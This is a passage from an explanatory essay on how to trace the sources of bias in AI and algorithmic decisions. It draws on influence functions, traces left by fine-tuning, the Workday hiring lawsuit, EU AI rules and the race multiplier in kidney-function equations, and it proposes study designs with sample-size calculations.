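Here g(z) is the direction in which example z pushes the weights during training, g(case) is the same direction for the case under study, and H describes how sharply the total error curves as the weights change. If g(z) and g(case) point the same way, removing z makes the model worse on the case. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied a version of this method to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

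*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) found that influence function estimates for neural networks often differ from the result of retraining without a given training example.

Even a perfect estimate of each example's influence could mislead an investigator looking for the source of a bias. Suppose a simple model learns how often surgeons are men from 1,000 sentences, 900 of which use "he". Removing one of the 900 lowers the model's estimate from 90% to 89.99% (899/999), so each sentence looks harmless. Removing 800 of the 900 lowers it to 50%. The merged face datasets posed the same problem. An investigator has to estimate the influence of whole sources and determine what data would have replaced them.

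Both tools need the training data, which for most commercial models only the developer has. OLMo is an exception, and its openness also allowed Vo and colleagues to compare Olmo 3 after each stage of training.

### Traces of fine-tuning

A vendor's own fine-tuning can leave marks inside a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. They fed 10,000 pieces of unrelated text to each model and to the version from before fine-tuning, and compared the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. For each of the first five words or word fragments, they calculated the average of

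δ = (activation in the fine-tuned model) − (activation in the original model).

They then found the words that δ most resembled, and added an amplified δ to the model's calculations to see what the model would write. With δ added, a model that had learned the baking facts was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and wrote about baking methods instead.

An AI agent with these clues identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, with a limit of 50 questions. The agent with the clues got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

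This might help an investigator who has a court order for a vendor's model and suspects that the vendor trained it on, say, old personnel files. But the traces indicate only the subject of the files, so the investigator still wouldn't know whose they were or whether they were biased. The traces are also easily weakened. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents mostly identified the broad subject at best. Broad post-training for chat left little or no trace, so a vendor that trained on varied data would probably leave too little for an investigator to interpret.

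### What incident databases record about causes

Aviation authorities investigate crashes and publish the causes. AI has no general equivalent, so researchers who want to count causes often use collections of news reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on the British police software, *Incident 1305*, illustrates the largest difficulty.

The entry lists the developer as unknown, although the National Physical Laboratory's report names Cognitec. A program, not a person, classified the main cause as "AI", the timing of the risk as "post-deployment", and the intent as "unintentional". Yet one of the four news reports attached to the entry describes police forces lobbying to keep using a system they knew was biased. The classification omits the threshold and the people who chose it, and the entry contains nothing about training data.

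The categories describe how a source presents a risk, not what caused it. Adding them up across the database would therefore measure press coverage, as classified by a program, and not whether AI harms begin with models or with deployers. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) present a more careful scheme for the same database in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. They accept that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. Under their scheme, experts infer likely technical causes and keep these inferences separate from what is known.

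### Mobley v. Workday

A court can order a company to hand over records that researchers and journalists never see. The fullest test of this in hiring is a case against Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections, some within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The court dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did.

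The plaintiffs suing Workday asked for the records that would help them most: the company's own bias tests and data on the people who had applied to its customers. A magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The test data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data were beyond Workday's control. Under its contracts, customers own that content, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone involved to work out a solution together.

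The ruling on bias tests may affect more than this case. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct such tests so that the results stay confidential. A company that follows this advice may learn which groups its software disadvantages, while the people in those groups can't find out. One of the judge's reasons was that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, so a legal duty to report test results would weaken the argument for keeping them confidential.

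The plaintiffs did obtain some records. Workday uses its own hiring tools, and the judge ordered it to produce the workforce and hiring reports it had prepared for federal agencies, because they could show what Workday knew about disparities. Those records cover only Workday's own workforce and hiring, and the company says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, several of which match rows of the applicant's table above. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, so applying through Workday is weak evidence that its AI played any part.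 The records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Workday also places responsibility downstream, saying that employers made all the decisions.

People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their declarations can't show whether a feature changed the rejection rate. Workday points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched a feature on, but they would do so even if the feature doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. Comparing the two sets of employers would be informative only with data on everyone who applied, including those who were hired.

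The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. Even a victory for the applicants might not reveal where any bias began, because a disparate impact claim depends on the effect of a practice, not on the origin of the software's errors. The applicants allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday denies. If they are right, the source would be private personnel records rather than a published dataset. In a later ruling, the court let them add allegations that the software used proxies for disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Proving those allegations could require evidence about which inputs affected the scores.

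Federal agencies have become less likely to use their own powers to gather evidence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump directed the commission and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

Other applicants have sought the missing records directly. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argued that the company's scores of job applicants are consumer reports, like credit reports. American law entitles people to see such reports and dispute mistakes in them. If the court agrees, applicants could see and dispute their scores (the second row of the table), but not the model or data behind them.

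### The EU's disclosure rules

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the official template, companies name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary can show that a model was trained on a named dataset, which is more than most developers used to disclose, but it doesn't give the demographic make-up of the data or let anyone search them.

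Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, still have to publish the training summary, though they are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The makers of a dataset released alone don't have to publish a summary, because a dataset is not a general-purpose model. Most firms that fine-tune a model don't have to either, because under the European Commission's guidelines they count as its provider only if they use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

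The middle rows of the table depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Makers of these systems will have to document where their data came from, check it for bias and design the systems to keep logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Makers will have to show the documentation to the authorities, but not to rejected applicants. The Act will also require component suppliers to give makers of high-risk systems the information they need, but it exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. An open-source face recognition model from a university could therefore end up in a product without this information.

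### Compensation without a known source

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because it lets a court assume a causal link that the injured person can't prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Suppose a calculator wrongly rates a patient's stroke risk as low, and the patient then has a stroke. A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the patient proves a defect and the injury is the kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show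 that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

Under the directive, no one has to identify the dataset that caused the calculator's error, because the manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including any free components. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university group that published the underlying model would normally not be liable, even if its model caused the error. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, which probably excludes a dataset published alone.

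A larger gap is that the directive does not cover most of the harms at issue here. It covers death, injury to physical or mental health, damage to property and loss of data. The preamble says that discrimination does not by itself give rise to liability, so the rejected applicant could not use the directive. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with its own disclosure rules and a presumption of causation for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

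The applicant would have to rely on EU discrimination law, under which an employer must disprove discrimination once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant who appeared to meet a job's requirements had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It added that a national court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one sign of discrimination.

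## Studies that would settle the question

A laboratory deciding what to publish needs to know which dataset or model caused an error, and so does a regulator choosing between rules for laboratories and rules for deployers. A court can sometimes award compensation without knowing this. In one medical case, researchers have followed a published model from its research data to patients, and their methods are a good starting point for studies of AI.

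### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it requires injecting a tracer and taking timed blood and urine samples. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when kidneys fail. They use an equation that researchers fitted to people whose GFR they had measured. Like the larger models, this equation is a research artefact, though it has only a few weights.

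*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes how race came to be included in two equations that estimate kidney function. Researchers developed the first in 1999 from 1,628 patients in the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) trial. Trial staff assigned ethnicity by skin colour, and the analysis counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other patients as white. Black patients had more creatinine than white patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR, so the equation raised every Black patient's estimate by about 21%. The second equation, CKD-EPI, appeared in 2009. Its developers pooled ten studies, with 8,254 people according to *Kidney function estimation equations*, and multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. Many of the Black participants came from a study that included nobody with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease.

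Laboratories adopted both. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) reports that MDRD was the more common, used in over 65% of North American clinical laboratories. Laboratory reports typically gave two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR is 20 or lower, and waiting time largely determines who is offered a kidney. Suppose that a Black patient and a white patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and that the 2009 equation without the multiplier gives 18 for both. The white patient starts to build up time. The Black patient's estimate is

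18 × 1.159 = 20.9,

which is above the cutoff. The Black patient has to wait until the figure before multiplication falls to 17.3 (20/1.159).

In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) estimated how long this wait might be. They took yearly blood tests from 1,616 Black adults with kidney disease and ran the 2009 equation on the results with and without the multiplier. During the study, 462 people fell below the cutoff of 20 with the multiplier and 589 without it. The median time to reach the cutoff was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 years without it. The patients, blood tests and cutoff were the same both times, so only the multiplier can explain the 1.9-year difference.

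The size of the delay still depends on which equation is used for comparison. Zelnick and colleagues also tried a race-free equation based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood. It put 448 people below the cutoff of 20, slightly fewer than the equation with the race multiplier did. If laboratories had used it instead, these patients would not have reached the cutoff any sooner.

### What changed when race was removed

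In September 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function, which researchers had fitted without using race. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost 66% of laboratories in a 2023 survey had adopted it. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national transplant waiting list, banned estimates that use race from 27 July 2022. From 5 January 2023, it gave transplant centres a year to review their lists and credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost.

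*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) describes how two OPTN committees disagreed about who should qualify. Some members wanted to exclude patients already on dialysis because their delay might have been caused by a doctor's late referral, which happens to patients of every race. The final policy included them but required the centre to find, for each patient, an old result that was above 20 with the multiplier and would have been 20 or lower without it (for example, 22 with it and 19 without). This but-for test shows whether the equation kept the patient above the cutoff, but not whether a doctor would have referred the patient at that point.

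Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured the effect of the credits on transplants among 181,314 candidates. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.0. The rate then declined slowly, but so did the rate for other candidates, so the relative gain lasted. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), although some of them would have received one anyway.

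The results only partly support the view of an outside expert, quoted in the same article, who took them to suggest that the policy did not harm patients of other races. Waiting-time credit doesn't add kidneys, so moving one person up the list moves others down. There were about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so if each additional transplant for a Black candidate had displaced one of the others, the others' transplant rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The plausible range for the change in their rate runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so complete displacement is unlikely, but substantial displacement is still possible.

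There is also no good evidence that the credits reduced deaths, although Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) write in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that they "undoubtedly saved the lives of Black patients". *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) shows that deaths per 100 patient-years on the waiting list fell for both Black candidates (from 5.14 to 4.27) and white candidates (from 6.35 to 5.17). *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for differences between candidates and found that the transplant rate had risen only for Black candidates, with no apparent difference in deaths between the groups. The follow-up was only 14 months, and most of the credited patients were still waiting.

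All these studies measure how the remedy affected people who were on the waiting list in 2023 or later. They miss patients whom the old equations delayed and who died before then or never joined the list, so they can't show how much harm the equations did over more than two decades.

The new equation also has drawbacks. Williams, who defends the race multiplier, reports that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR by 3.7 for Black people and 0.5 for everyone else, while the new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black people and overestimates it by 3.9 for everyone else. By these figures, the difference in error between the groups has grown from 3.2 to 7.5 and changed direction. Williams adds that about 5.5 million people who are not Black would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease. Research teams disagree about how much accuracy is lost when race is left out. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration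 Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that one team found only modest bias and another found larger bias and poorer accuracy.

Near the transplant cutoff, the evidence is less favourable to the multiplier. Among Black patients with a measured GFR of 20 to 25, Zelnick and colleagues found that the 2009 estimates were 5.1 too high with the multiplier and 1.3 too high without it. However, almost any estimate will tend to look too high among people selected for a low measured value. The study had no white patients for comparison, so it can't show whether the equation overestimated their kidney function as well.

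A lower estimate of kidney function can bring a patient closer to a transplant, but it can also hurt that patient. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations with 340 Black patients from early drug trials. Removing race from the estimate meant that 61% to 163% more patients, depending on the drug, would be excluded from treatment or given an adjusted dose because of the kidney limits. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* adds that some people may no longer qualify to donate a kidney, or may lose access to certain scans.

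The kidney case is still strong evidence that a published model can delay care for one racial group. The delay was unusually easy to trace to the model. Race was a multiplier in a printed formula, so anyone could remove it and recalculate. Laboratories used the formula as published, without fine-tuning. Hospitals often keep creatinine results for years, the cutoff was the same nationwide, and a national registry records who receives a kidney.

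A neural network has no single weight for race, but race may still influence its outputs through other inputs. Removing that influence usually requires retraining the network, which also changes many unrelated outputs. Tracing the effects of race therefore takes a planned study, and four designs could each provide part of the answer.

### Swapping only the model

The nearest equivalent of Zelnick and colleagues' recalculation is to build the same product from two pretrained models, one more biased than the other. A hiring vendor, for example, would fine-tune both models on the same data and randomly assign each applicant to one of the two products. The effect is the gap between groups with the product built on the more biased model, minus the gap with the other product. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike on average, so any difference beyond chance must come from the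 pretrained model.

Comparing the release with no release, a better version or a guarded release can give different answers, so the alternative has to match the decision at issue. It also has to be a model the vendor could realistically have used. The vendor should fine-tune each model several times, because two runs with identical data can differ by chance.

A sensible rule when comparing two products is to set each one's threshold so that both select the same share of applicants overall. The two face recognition algorithms in the British tests scored faces on different scales, so applying one's threshold to the other would have been meaningless.

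The vendor can also run the second product as a shadow system, which scores every applicant without anyone seeing or using the result. This allows the two products to be compared on the same applicants. The test can show that the second product would have recommended someone the first did not, but not whether a recruiter would have followed the recommendation.

Researchers have already made this kind of swap in laboratory experiments on fine-tuning, for instance by replacing RoBERTa's weights with random ones. But they used public datasets, so they had no employers, applicants or decisions to follow.

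### Crossing the model with settings and reviewers

Testing a swap under only one set of conditions can miss an effect that appears under others. In the invented face-matching example, the biased model added 4.9 points to the gap at a low threshold and nothing at a high one. A police force that tested the swap only at the high threshold would wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

A factorial experiment tests every combination. With two models, two thresholds and two kinds of human review, there are eight versions of the system. Researchers can then calculate the interaction, which is how much the effect of one factor depends on another. If G is the gap between groups, the interaction between model and threshold is

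[G(biased, low) − G(less biased, low)] − [G(biased, high) − G(less biased, high)].

In the example, the interaction is 4.9 − 0 = 4.9 points. An interaction near zero would mean that the model adds the same amount whatever the threshold.

The crisis-line experiment by Adam and colleagues crossed two of these factors, the model and how its output was presented. But the researchers introduced the bias themselves through fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't test bias from an upstream source.

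Human reviewers complicate such experiments, because they may treat a case differently depending on how many AI recommendations they have seen. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated two judges who handled cases with and without algorithmic advice. The advised cases were either split evenly between the judges or all given to one of them. This choice changed the estimated effect of the advice on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. Researchers who ignore this could mistake the effect of how they assigned cases for racial bias.

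This was a simulation, so the tenfold figure may not apply to real judges. It is still a good reason to give each reviewer roughly the mix of cases they would see in normal use. Each reviewer should also stay with one version throughout, because Vicente and Matute found that people can keep making a biased AI's errors after they stop using it.

### Withdrawals as natural experiments

Nobody has to arrange an experiment if the world supplies one. A laboratory may withdraw a model, or a company may retire an old version and force its customers onto a new one. Some deployers are exposed to the change and others, which use something else, are not. The estimate is called a difference in differences:

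effect = [G(exposed, after) − G(exposed, before)] − [G(unexposed, after) − G(unexposed, before)].

Suppose the gap falls from 5 points to 3 at employers using the withdrawn model, and from 4 to 3.5 at other employers. The withdrawal then narrowed the gap by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. Subtracting the change at other employers removes the effect of whatever was changing everywhere, such as a new law or a tighter job market.

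The main assumption is that the gap would have changed by the same amount at both sets of employers if nobody had withdrawn the model. Researchers can't verify this, but they can check whether the two gaps moved together in earlier years. They also have to assume that nothing else, such as the recruiting staff, changed only at the exposed employers.

A study of what happens when a hiring model is withdrawn is reliable only if the mix of applicants stays similar, employers using the model did not change their behaviour in anticipation, and the withdrawal does not affect the comparison group. Researchers also need to know who was using the model and who actually stopped. After some face datasets were withdrawn, many users kept working with copies, so a comparison based only on the withdrawal date would have understated the effect of stopping.

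The kidney reforms show how much the choice of comparison matters. They applied to every transplant centre, so analysts have to compare groups of patients instead of exposed and unexposed centres. Li gives each group's chance of receiving a deceased-donor kidney within a year of joining the waiting list, for people who joined in the year before or the year after the July 2022 ban.

| Group | Before | After | Change (points) | Black candidates' change minus this group's |
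|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.71% | 26.91% | +3.20 | – |
| White | 20.57% | 21.75% | +1.18 | +2.02 |
| Hispanic | 23.03% | 23.89% | +0.86 | +2.34 |
| Asian | 18.01% | 21.26% | +3.25 | −0.05 |

Black candidates gained about two points compared with white or Hispanic candidates and nothing compared with Asian candidates. The last estimate is imprecise because the Asian group is small. Its plausible range is −2.2 to 2.1, while the range for the comparison with white candidates is 0.7 to 3.4. The ranges overlap, but reporting only one comparison could mislead readers. The waiting-time credits began less than six months after the ban, so these figures can't separate the effect of the new equation from that of the credits.

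A better opportunity may come if British police forces switch from Cognitec's algorithm to Idemia's at different times from 2027. Researchers could then compare changes in wrong matches at forces that have switched with changes at forces that have not. They would need each force's threshold before and after, since a new threshold could have the same effect as a new algorithm.

### Following single cases

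The fourth design works backwards from a single decision. For each case, a deployer would store the input, the model version, the threshold, any prompts, the output and what the reviewer did. An investigator could then rerun the case with a less biased model, keeping everything else the same, much as transplant centres recalculated old blood results.

A language model may answer differently each time, so one rerun is not enough to measure its effect on a decision. If an applicant is rejected in 80 of 100 runs with the biased model and 30 of 100 with the alternative, the biased model raised the chance of rejection by 50 percentage points, but nobody can tell for certain whether it caused the original rejection.

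Missing records can easily limit this method, as the kidney reviews show. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 274 Black patients were candidates for credit. Staff obtained it for 109 of them, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory result on file, often because other clinics had done their blood tests. The remaining 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant.

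Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time in the first year, though the share varied between centres. The study's lead researcher said that people with better access to care probably also had better access to old results (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). A remedy that depends on records can therefore miss the people who were worst served to begin with. In 2025, an OPTN committee proposed that centres list in writing the sources they will search and document each search (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

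AI deployers could avoid this by keeping the records from the start. Investigators should study a random sample of all decisions as well as complaints. Complaints alone, like the list of wrongful arrests, can't show how common the errors are because they don't include the total number of cases.

### How many people a study needs

A live swap has four cells, one for each combination of two models and two groups. Suppose that the selection rate p is about the same in all four, and that d is the smallest change in the gap worth detecting. The number of people needed in each cell is

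n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × p(1 − p) / d².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models do not differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size d. With 10% selected and a change of one percentage point,

n = 7.84 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 28,200,

or about 113,000 people in all. A two-point change would need only a quarter as many. If one group makes up just 10% of applicants, the total rises to about 314,000, because the estimate for the smaller group is so much less certain.

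Detecting interactions requires larger samples. To detect a one-point difference between the model's effects at low and high thresholds, researchers need about 56,000 people in each of eight cells, or about 450,000 in total. Most single employers couldn't get a sample that large, but a large vendor could. The study of the vendor pymetrics covered 4.2 million applications.

Rare harms are even harder to study. Suppose one face search in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, and a new algorithm would change the gap between two groups by half that rate, or 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that change would take about 500,000 searches, or 125,000 for each combination of group and algorithm. British police made some 291,000 searches in a year, so even a trial that included every search would take nearly two years, and longer if the groups were unequal in size. Researchers would do better to measure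 wrong matches, which are far more common, and study separately how often officers act on them.

A shadow test needs far fewer people than a live trial because both products score everyone. Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men apply. The biased product rejects 200 women whom the alternative accepts, and the alternative rejects 100 women whom the biased product accepts. Among men, each product rejects 100 whom the other accepts. The biased product has then widened the gap between men and women by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. If the same 20,000 people took part in a live trial with a 10% selection rate, the margin would be about 1.7 points, too wide to detect the effect.

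If human reviewers differ in how they treat the two groups, the study needs more people than the formula gives. Suppose the gap between the groups in each reviewer's decisions varies across reviewers with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The study then needs about 22% more people if each reviewer handles 100 people from each group, and more than three times the formula's number if each handles 1,000. Adding reviewers is therefore better than giving a few reviewers more cases.

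### Access, ethics and spillovers

Outside researchers can't run most of these studies alone. Swapping the pretrained model requires the vendor's fine-tuning data and settings, and measuring a gap in outcomes between groups requires knowing applicants' race or gender, which many deployers don't record. A university could more easily work with a hospital that builds its own system on an open model, although the results might not hold for commercial products. In a dispute over a closed product, a regulator or court could order a shadow test without making the model public.

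Assigning people to a model already known to treat them worse is hard to justify. If the biased model is in use and a better one is ready, the deployer can switch its offices to the better one in random order. Every office eventually gets it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. But the delay can harm people. Nine of the 274 patients in Chicago had died by the time staff assessed them, so randomly delaying some centres' reviews to get a better estimate would have been very difficult to defend. For a hiring tool, a delay of a few weeks may be acceptable, particularly if nobody yet knows which version is fairer.

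Competition between applicants can distort a trial. Suppose an employer has 100 interview places and randomly assigns women to the old or new product. Ten women scored by the new product take places that would otherwise have gone to ten women scored by the old one. In the trial, women appear to do 20 places better under the new product, but women as a whole have gained nothing. Randomly assigning whole vacancies, so that everyone competing for a job is scored by the same product, avoids most of this distortion. Transplant trials would have the same problem, because every candidate in an area competes for the same kidneys.

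### What the possible results would show

No single study design can separate all the explanations. A randomised swap isolates the effect of the upstream model, but researchers can see what deployers use in its place only when the model is withdrawn. They would have to interpret the results together, as in this table.

| Result | Most likely explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The less biased model narrows the gap by a similar amount at every setting and with every reviewer | Upstream cause | Whether deployers could really have used that model |
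| Swapping the model changes nothing, but a new threshold or different reviewers narrow the gap | Downstream cause | Whether the study was large enough to detect a small upstream effect |
| Swapping the model matters only at some settings or with some reviewers | Joint cause | How many deployers use those settings |
| Changing the model or the task data alone does nothing, but changing both narrows the gap | Upstream and downstream causes that are each sufficient | Whether the two sources contain the same stereotype |
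| The swap narrows the gap in a trial, but the gap stays the same at exposed deployers after a withdrawal | Substitution by an equally biased model | Whether deployers really stopped using the withdrawn one |
| The gap widens at exposed deployers after a withdrawal, compared with the others | Substitution by something worse, such as more biased software or staff | Whether thresholds or applicants changed at the same time |
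| The gap narrows equally at exposed and unexposed deployers | A general trend, or a withdrawal that affected both | Whether the unexposed deployers used a copy or descendant of the model |
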